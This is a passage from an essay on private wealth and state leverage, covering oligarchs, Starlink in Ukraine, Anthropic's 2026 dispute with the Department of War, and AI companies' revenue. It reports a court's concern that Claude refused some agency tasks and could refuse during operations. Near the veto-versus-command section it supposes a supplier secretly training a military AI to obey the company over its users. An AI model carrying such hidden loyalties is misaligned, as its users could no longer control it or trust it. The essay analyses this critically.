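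The banker Oleg Tinkov called the war in Ukraine insane in April 2022. He said that officials then threatened to nationalise his bank, and that he had to sell his 35% stake for about 3% of its value. The bank denied that it had been threatened. Potanin, who had devised the loans-for-shares scheme and stayed loyal to the Kremlin, bought the stake.

Some loyal owners have also lost their companies. Since 2022 prosecutors have asked courts to reverse old privatisations or seize companies from owners they accuse of corruption or foreign ties. The Moscow law firm NSP estimated in 2025 that the state had taken assets worth 3.9 trillion roubles, or about $50 billion, in three years. Konstantin Strukov, a gold producer who sat in a regional parliament for the ruling party, lost his company in 2025.

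Sanctions also showed that money held abroad is under another government's control. Britain allowed Abramovich to sell Chelsea football club in 2022 only on condition that he did not receive the proceeds. The sanctions probably made rich Russians more dependent on Putin, because their fortunes were less safe abroad. Forbes counted 140 Russian billionaires in 2025, up from 83 in 2022, yet they had almost no say over the war.

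### Jack Ma and the Riyadh Ritz-Carlton

China's government subdued the billionaire Jack Ma without taking his companies. Ma had founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, which ran the payment service Alipay and arranged loans for hundreds of millions of people. In October 2020, shortly before Ant was due to sell shares worth more than $34 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, he gave a speech accusing Chinese regulators and banks of stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

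Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months. Alibaba paid a $2.8 billion fine in 2021, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, though he had not challenged the Communist Party's rule. He kept a fortune of more than $20 billion, and in 2025 he sat in the front row when President Xi Jinping met business leaders. Regulators had reason to worry about Ant, which passed nearly all the risk of its loans to banks, but they had known this for years and stopped the listing days after the speech.

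In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen rounded up or summoned in November 2017, in what he called a campaign against corruption. The authorities held many of them, including Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, an international investor worth about $17 billion, in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. Most went free without a public trial after signing over money, property or shares. The government valued the settlements at more than $100 billion, although the finance minister reported only about $13 billion in cash the following year. The New York Times reported that guards had beaten some detainees and that one had died, which the government denied.

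Unlike Russia's oligarchs, one detainee, Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, had commanded an armed force. He led the National Guard, a separate army recruited from tribes loyal to the royal family, but he held his command by royal appointment. The king dismissed him on the day of the arrests, and the Guard did not try to free him.

A government can also use the threat of confiscation to direct wealth instead of taking it. Guriev and Rachinsky compare Putin with General Park Chung-hee, who seized power in South Korea in 1961. Park arrested businessmen and fined the founder of Samsung, who supposedly held 19% of the national wealth. No big business family lost much of its fortune, and Park later gave cheap loans to companies that exported successfully.

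Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and Park's Korea all had courts that would not stand up to the ruler. Owners are safer where judges are independent, because the government needs a better case and more time to act against them. But that safety comes from the law, so it does not help an owner who wants to take power illegally.

### Kolomoisky's battalions

Ihor Kolomoisky's career in Ukraine shows what a tycoon can do when the state is weak. He and his partner owned PrivatBank, the country's largest bank, along with airlines, factories and the television channel 1+1. The state owned just over half of the oil producer Ukrnafta, but Kolomoisky controlled it because its managers answered to him.

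In February 2014 Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled and Russian troops began to seize Crimea. Ukraine's acting defence minister said the army had only about 6,000 combat-ready soldiers. In March the new government appointed Kolomoisky governor of Dnipropetrovsk, a large industrial region in the east. In April armed separatists began to take over towns in neighbouring Donetsk. Kolomoisky spent millions of dollars of his own money on volunteer battalions, the best known being Dnipro-1, and offered $10,000 for each captured Russian fighter. The separatists never gained a foothold in his region. For about a year he had wealth, office and influence over armed men at the same time, which none of the Russian oligarchs had achieved.

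Many Ukrainians admired Kolomoisky for this. But Dnipro-1 was formally a police unit under the interior ministry, and the state took over the battalions' pay and supplies as it recovered. In March 2015 parliament changed company law so that the government could replace the managers of Ukrnafta. Armed men linked to Kolomoisky occupied the offices of the state pipeline company and then of Ukrnafta. President Petro Poroshenko demanded that governors give up their "pocket armies", and the interior minister told the armed men to hand over their weapons. Kolomoisky resigned as governor within days, and no battalion fought to keep him in office. The battalions' members had volunteered to fight Russia and had no reason to attack their own government over an oil company.

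In December 2016 Ukraine's government nationalised PrivatBank after the central bank found a hole of about $5.5 billion in its accounts. Kolomoisky, a former owner, still had influence. His television channel had made the comedian Volodymyr Zelensky a star and gave his presidential campaign friendly coverage in 2019. Three days before Zelensky won, a Kyiv court ruled that the nationalisation had been illegal. But Ukraine needed loans from the International Monetary Fund, which insisted that former owners should not get failed banks back. In 2020 parliament passed a law preventing their return, with Zelensky's support.

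After Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government used wartime powers to take the private shares in Ukrnafta. In September 2023 a Kyiv court ordered Kolomoisky's detention on suspicion of fraud and money laundering, which he denies. In 2025 the High Court in London found him and his partner liable for defrauding PrivatBank of about $1.9 billion. He had been most powerful in 2014, when the government could not pay for its own defence without his money.

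## Owning a service the state depends on

Eight years after Ukraine's government needed Kolomoisky's money, its army came to rely on Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network.

Leverage through dependence is the power an owner gains from being able to withhold something the state needs. With a purchase, a donor gives up money and hopes an official will do something in return. An owner with leverage may not have to spend anything, because the state complies to avoid losing the service. Musk's donations in the 2026 midterms achieved little, but in 2022 he hindered a naval attack by declining to extend his satellite coverage.

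### When a supplier has leverage

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. A party's dependence grows with how much it wants what the other supplies and shrinks if it can get that elsewhere. A supplier therefore has most leverage over a government when its service has few substitutes and would take a long time to replace. For its threat to withhold the service to be credible, the supplier must also be able to stop providing it and willing to bear the lost sales and any government retaliation.

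Suppose a service is worth $50 million a month more to an army than the next best alternative, and replacing it would take a year and cost $100 million. Losing the service would cost the government $700 million (12 × 50 + 100), so it should concede no more than that to keep it. If a rival could take over within a month, the figure would fall to $150 million (50 + 100). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government might pay for a backup it hopes never to use.

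A government can end its dependence by finding rival suppliers, compelling the owner to provide the service or nationalizing the service. The East India Company eventually did without the Jagat Seths' bank, and the Russian state took over Yukos. Seizure works less well if the service depends on skilled people who can resign. A seized satellite network or AI developer might lose the engineers who keep it working, while an oil well keeps producing under a new owner.

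### Starlink in Ukraine

On 24 February 2022, as Russia's invasion began, a Russian cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Two days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, publicly asked Musk for Starlink terminals, the small dishes that connect users to the satellites. Musk switched on the service within hours, and the first terminals arrived on 28 February. Ukrainian soldiers soon used them to direct artillery and send video from drones.

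SpaceX bore much, but not all, of the early cost. According to company figures that CNN published in October 2022, the United States, Poland and other donors had paid at least part of the price of about 85% of the 20,000 terminals then in Ukraine. SpaceX had asked the Pentagon to take over the funding, which it estimated at nearly $400 million for the next year. After public criticism, Musk said the company would keep paying.

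The best-known dispute concerns Ukraine's 2022 naval drone attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) claimed that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Isaacson corrected this within days. Coverage there had never been on, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions prevented the company from serving Crimea without government approval, and that he would have turned the service on if President Biden had told him to.

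In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious incident. Three people familiar with the matter said Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. At least a hundred terminals lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson that November, so any effect was temporary.

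Musk admits refusing to extend coverage to Crimea, and he had a legal reason for it. Cutting off soldiers in the middle of an advance would be a much greater use of power, but the evidence for it comes mainly from anonymous sources. Either way, the Ukrainian government had no contract that let it overrule him.

The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine. According to The New York Times, it ordered 400 to 500 additional terminals on terms that let the Pentagon, rather than Musk or Ukraine, decide where in Ukraine they would work. The terminals still relied on Musk's satellites. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's Starlink access while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied this. If the report was right, the US government was using Ukraine's dependence on a private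 American company as leverage for its own purposes.

Musk wrote in March 2025 that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, though he added that he never would. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable.

The alternatives to Starlink were much smaller. The French company Eutelsat had about 650 satellites in low orbit in 2025, while Starlink had more than 7,000. Germany was paying for Eutelsat's service in Ukraine, but Eutelsat's chief executive told Reuters that April that it had fewer than a thousand terminals there, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. The European Union has commissioned its own network of about 290 satellites, which it does not expect to be fully working until around 2030. When a software fault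 took Starlink down for two and a half hours in July 2025, a Ukrainian commander reported that it was down along the whole front.

Russian troops also came to depend on smuggled Starlink terminals. In February 2026 SpaceX, working with Ukraine's defence ministry, blocked terminals that Ukraine had not registered, and Russian units lost their connections. Ukraine gained from SpaceX's control this time, but it had to ask the company to act. So far, governments have done more to limit Musk's discretion through contracts than to find a substitute for his network.

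Some governments accept similar dependence in software. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* reports that Poland signed a five-year deal in November 2026, worth about $300 million, for Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that analyses battlefields and helps identify targets. Poland's defence minister said the armed forces would keep all the servers and data. According to the newsletter, this does not settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave after three years. France decided in June to replace Palantir at its internal intelligence service with a domestic supplier.

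### What Anthropic refused

The main AI case so far began with a contract between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

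Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the system would kill without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It therefore lacked the control that SpaceX has over its terminals, which work only while connected to the company's satellites. Anthropic could still withhold future models, but that would be a serious threat only if the department could not get equally good ones from someone else.

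In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

The department objected that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits, but that the department would have to call the company in real time to request one. A question from an Anthropic executive about Claude's use in an operation also worried the department. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) identifies the operation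 from the court record as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and told him that the department had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier.

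Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. According to a preliminary ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), this restriction would have excluded a defence contractor merely for using Claude in a customer service chatbot. The court added that the government had never before applied the supply chain label to an American company.

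The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The disputed contract was worth at most $100 million a year, so Anthropic stood to lose at least twenty times the contract's annual value.

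### Two courts disagree

The department used two laws that define supply chain risks differently, so Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation in April. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed the risk of financial harm to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war. The court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

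| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Necessary | Not necessary |
| Reason for the designation | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | The failed contract talks |
| Failure to hear Anthropic first | Unconstitutional | Excusable because of urgency |
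| Result | Wider bans and first designation blocked | Second designation remains in force |

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. FASCSA covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, though RedState quotes him as saying he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. The court also accepted the department's fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

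But the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Judge Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk before the quarrel became public. She noted that Anthropic had kept the same limits for two years while the department praised its work, and that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection between Anthropic's public statements and the designation.

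Judge Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, because an official who feared sabotage would be unlikely to try to sign a contract with the suspected saboteur the next day. The motive does not settle whether FASCSA allows the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could reach far beyond AI. Under that reading, the department might treat a logistics company as a supply chain risk for refusing to send employees into a war zone without protection.

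The government therefore cannot enforce the ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the department can keep the company out of its own contracts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition as arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

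On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court rarely grants such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will this time, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by the end of November.

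### Who won?

One reading is that the state showed its supremacy. Hegseth asked for unrestricted use, and when Anthropic refused, he removed it from military contracts and turned to its competitors. The company could not delay any operation, and it had offered to help the department change suppliers. An appeals court then upheld his decision, although the department had skipped legally required steps. Other suppliers will have noticed that refusing one contract term put billions of dollars of business at risk.

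The opposite reading is that Anthropic showed its bargaining power. The government banned the company and in the same announcement required it to keep providing services for up to six months, which suggests that the department could not replace Claude immediately. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. News reports in the court record describe the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use it. Anthropic never accepted the department's terms, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, while the designation was still in force.

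OpenAI's contracts partly support this second reading. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its work for the department also excludes mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If those terms are as strict as Anthropic's, the department gave OpenAI the terms it had punished Anthropic for demanding. But Amodei told his employees in February that OpenAI's agreed safeguards were "safety theater". The public descriptions of the two contracts do not show how differently they would work in practice.

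Neither side could force the other to agree. The government could do much more harm to Anthropic than Anthropic could do to it, mainly because the department had other suppliers. Anthropic could withstand the punishment because most of its customers were private businesses and a court stopped the government from driving them away. A company that sold only to the military, or worked in a country without independent courts, would probably have given in.

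Mythos suggests how the balance could change. If one developer had a model that no rival could match for a year or more, excluding that developer would hurt the government far more than it did in March 2026. The government would then have a stronger reason to compel the developer, so becoming more important to the state would not necessarily give the developer more freedom.

### What a government can do to an AI developer

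The United States government has several legal powers over AI developers, but it has used only some of them.

| Power | What it allows | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement exclusion | Keeping a company out of government contracts | Used against Anthropic in 2026 |
| Defense Production Act | Putting government orders first and demanding information | Used in 2024 to make developers report on powerful models, and threatened against Anthropic in 2026 |
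| Export controls | Restricting sales of technology abroad | Used on advanced chips since 2022 |
| Licensing | Requiring permission to train or release a model | No general federal licence |
| Nationalisation | Taking over a company or its assets | Not used against an AI developer |

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders. Lawyers disagree about whether it could force a developer to retrain a model or supply one on terms the developer has never offered. Hegseth did not test this, perhaps because excluding Anthropic was legally simpler. Engineers forced to retrain a model might also do poor work, and the department would find it hard to tell whether they could have done better.

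Export controls have mainly affected chipmakers and their foreign customers. A rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration would have required licences to export the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 before companies had to comply. Chip controls still affect developers by influencing where they can build data centres and whom they compete with.

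Licensing would give the government more control than any of the powers it has used, because the government could stop a model before anyone depended on it. China already requires companies to register generative AI services and have them assessed before offering them to the public. In the United States, federal testing before release is voluntary under an executive order of June 2026.

The federal government would probably need an act of Congress to take over an American company. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. The government can also gain influence by buying shares. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants that Congress had already approved.

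The White House also tried a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. AP reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. It sets no penalty for breaking it, though a company that lied to the public about complying might violate consumer protection law.

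Anthropic signed the accord four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts. The accord did not lift the exclusion, and the government gave up none of its powers over the companies. The accord could still help regulators if the auditors find problems and publish them. But a president who wanted to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model would need one of the powers in the table or a new law.

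### The difference between a veto and command

Anthropic's terms would have prevented the use of its model for two purposes, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. The department could still carry out either purpose with another supplier's model or without AI, so Anthropic could veto only the use of its own model.

The strength of such a veto depends on the state's alternatives. If only one company's model could control a large swarm of drones, the company could stop the state from having one by refusing to supply the model. Musk's refusal over Crimea came close to this, because Ukraine's naval drones relied on Starlink and Ukraine had no other way to guide them. An owner who can choose where a service works could also influence a war without giving an order, since an army will prefer to advance where its communications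 work.

Even so, Musk could not have told the drones to attack a different target, and no Ukrainian unit would have taken orders from him. Command means that armed people or machines follow someone's orders, even against their government's wishes. Prigozhin briefly had that, but neither SpaceX nor Anthropic ever has. A supplier could come closer to command if it secretly trained a military AI system to obey the company over its users. This hidden loyalty would be far more dangerous than an open refusal, because officers would not know they needed a replacement. Anthropic, by contrast, stated its two limits in the contract, and the department had months to look for another supplier before it demanded that Anthropic drop them.

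## AI revenue beside the budgets of states

Anthropic could refuse the Department of War's demands partly because its private customers paid it far more than the department did. By the end of October 2026, its customers were paying it at a rate of about $81 billion a year. That is roughly eight times the government budget of the country of Georgia, but less than 2% of what the US federal government collects. Relative to the federal government, AI companies are still smaller than Standard Oil was at its height, though they are growing much faster than it did.

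### What Anthropic and OpenAI take in

Both companies usually describe their sales with a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, typically by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12 (Willison, 2026). A run rate excludes costs, and for a fast-growing company it can be far higher than the revenue from any actual year.

Anthropic's figures are the more reliable of the two because it published them in a filing to list its shares, and a company is legally liable for false statements in such a filing. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives the $81 billion run rate from the filing and revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter. Four such quarters would come to about $68 billion.

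OpenAI is private, so its figures come mostly from unnamed people who have seen its accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. But *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, put it at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. The lower figure fits better with The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), since $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion a year.

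Together, the two companies had a run rate of about $131 billion. The total is rough because the companies count revenue differently. It also leaves out Google and other companies whose AI sales are mixed with the rest of their business.

### What they spend

Anthropic roughly breaks even on its operations. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when its computing costs rose. In 2025 it lost $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

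Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but very little of that was money spent. Anthropic had borrowed by issuing notes that lenders could convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it might have to hand over, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent in those six months.

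OpenAI is spending much more than it earns. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion at the end of September, enough for about three years at that pace.

Anthropic has also promised suppliers of computing power nearly $900 billion over many years, and OpenAI has promised them about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Tully found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts it had listed by October, even if it never used the capacity. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the 12 months after September. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic will need further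 growth or its investors' money just to meet those commitments.

### Revenue, profit, market value and personal wealth

People often call all of these "money", but different people control each of them, and nobody can spend a market value.

| Sum | Anthropic in late 2026 | Who may direct it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $81 billion run rate | Managers, under the board |
| Profit | Operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter | The board |
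| Market value | About $1.5 trillion at the offering price | Nobody |
| A founder's spendable wealth | Some part of about $20 billion | The founder |

Managers may spend a company's revenue on its business, which can include politics, but not on themselves. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, about 0.05% of its run rate. Most revenue has to go to suppliers and employees. Suppliers have contractual rights if Anthropic fails to pay rent on its computing capacity, so diverting a large share of revenue to a political project would soon put that capacity at risk.

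A company's board decides whether to reinvest profit or pay it to shareholders. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay no dividend in the foreseeable future. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. This gives them more freedom than most boards to spend money on unprofitable projects.

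Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The $1.5 trillion includes shares that employees may receive later; without them, it was $1.1 trillion. Within about two weeks of the listing, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price of $83 and then rose to 45% above it. That increase added more than $600 billion to the company's market value without giving it any cash.

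A company raises cash when it sells new shares. Anthropic (2026) reported selling $119.5 billion of shares in total, including $26 billion sold privately to Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies. Anthropic received nearly all of the money. Existing shareholders received only about $2 billion, although their holdings were worth hundreds of times as much on paper.

Reuters estimated that Anthropic's seven founders each held shares worth about $20 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. They plan to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion before tax (Inquisitr, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). A founder can borrow against shares instead of selling them, but the lender can demand repayment or take the shares if the price falls.

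### Who controls the company

Anthropic's founders have far more votes than their shareholdings would give them. Together they control a special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote in deciding how to vote that share. Dario Amodei therefore needs at least three of the other six founders to agree with him.

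Even together, the seven founders cannot choose most of the board. The general vote fills three of the seven seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and appoint their own successors. The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, but the directors it elects could.

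Outside investors have much less say. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, both in shares with no general vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes this arrangement as protecting Anthropic's mission from investor pressure. The arrangement also removes a check on how the company uses its money, because shareholders who disliked a political project could sue or sell but could not vote the board out. The main safeguard is that the founders and the trust would have to agree, which may be easier in a company whose leaders share strong beliefs about AI.

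Some other technology companies give one person more control. Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta and can choose its entire board. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Sam Altman received no shares when the company restructured in October 2025. He can influence how OpenAI spends billions of dollars, but its market value did not make him a fortune, as SpaceX and Tesla did for Elon Musk.

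### How far AI revenue is from government budgets

The US federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year and spent about $900 billion on defence. Georgia's annual state budget is roughly $10 billion. To match a budget, a company's revenue must double log₂(budget ÷ revenue) times. Federal receipts are about 64 times Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion, so its revenue would have to double about six times to match them.

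| | Anthropic ($81 billion) | OpenAI ($50 billion) | Both ($131 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of federal receipts | 1.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Doublings to match them | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Share of US defence spending | 9% | 6% | 15% |
| Doublings to match it | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Multiple of Georgia's state budget | 8 | 5 | 13 |

If OpenAI's run rate was $70 billion, it would need 6.2 doublings instead of 6.7 to match federal receipts. The journalists' $20 billion disagreement therefore makes little difference to this comparison.

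These ratios make the companies look closer to governments than they are. The US government has large commitments too, such as pensions and interest, but it can raise taxes and borrow easily. In fiscal year 2025 it borrowed about $1.8 trillion to cover its deficit, more than Anthropic's value at the offering price.

### Why recent growth is a poor guide

Anthropic's run rate would have to double six times to grow from $81 billion to $5.2 trillion. It recently multiplied by nine in ten months. Willison quotes Anthropic's announcements that it was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $30 billion by 6 April. It reached $65 billion at the end of July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). The table shows how long the six doublings would take at the pace of each period.

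| Period in 2026 | Change in run rate | Time to double | Time to reach $5.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to early April | $9 billion to $30 billion | 1.8 months | 11 months |
| Early April to July | $30 billion to $65 billion | 3.4 months | 21 months |
| August to October | $65 billion to $81 billion | 9.5 months | 4.8 years |

The forecast ranges from late 2027 to the summer of 2031, depending on which few months of growth one extrapolates. Growth was uneven even within the last period. Anthropic added $10 billion in October, a pace that would double its revenue in a little over five months. OpenAI's revenue hardly grew in October and November, after users gave its GPT-6.2 model a mixed reception.

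These companies will probably grow more slowly as they get larger. Kahawatungu reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. Few businesses could multiply their AI budgets by nine again. More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are already substantial customers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

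Customers can also switch. Khaleej Times reports that Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, wants to use its own models more. It also cites a Capgemini survey in which 59% of executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Supply is another limit. Anthropic's suppliers have to borrow to build data centres, and Anthropic's filing warns that capacity may arrive late or not at all if they cannot get the loans.

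Government revenue is growing too. If Anthropic's run rate doubled every year and federal receipts rose by 5% a year, the run rate would match receipts in about six and a half years, when they would be about $7.1 trillion, instead of the six years it would take if receipts stayed flat. Successful AI companies would add to those receipts through taxes on their profits, their employees' pay and their investors' gains. But individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so receipts might grow more slowly if AI replaced many workers.

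### Forecasts of trillions

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he found it hard to imagine AI revenue not reaching trillions of dollars a year before 2030. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to double about every ten months for three years to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029. Anthropic grew at close to that pace between August and October, but OpenAI has grown much more slowly since September. Amodei was talking about the whole industry, so the two companies would not have to earn all of it.

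OpenAI's expectations are lower. CNBC reported in February 2026 that the company was forecasting more than $280 billion in revenue for 2030, and according to CNA, it expects $105 billion in 2027. Its revenue in November was already nearly 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter.

Amodei has an interest in persuading investors that the market is huge, but he also told Patel that he would not spend as if the forecast were certain, because Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for $1 trillion of revenue and then earned only $800 billion. In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain estimated that by 2030 the AI industry would need $2 trillion a year in revenue to pay for its computing power, and would fall about $800 billion short.

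Investors are also unsure. Some cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in autumn 2026, after seeing some of its accounts. Trillions in revenue by 2030 seem possible to me only if nearly everything goes well and businesses make large cuts to other spending, such as wages. Even $2 trillion in revenue would be less than 40% of current federal receipts.

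### Standard Oil and earlier fortunes

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined around 90% of American oil at its peak. The company was very large relative to the federal government, which collected only about 2% of GDP in 1911, compared with about 17% today.

| Private actor | Sum | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, early 1760s | Dividends of £190,000 a year | British public revenue | 2% |
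| East India Company, 1766–67 | £2.55 million of net revenue from Bengal | British public revenue | 23% |
| Standard Oil, 1906 | Profit of about $83 million | US federal receipts | 14% |
| Standard Oil, 1911 | Market value of about $660 million | US federal receipts | 94% |
| Ivanishvili, 2012 | Fortune of $6.4 billion | Georgia's state budget | Over 100% |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Run rate of $81 billion | US federal receipts | 1.6% |
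| Anthropic, November 2026 | Market value of $1.5 trillion | US federal receipts | 29% |

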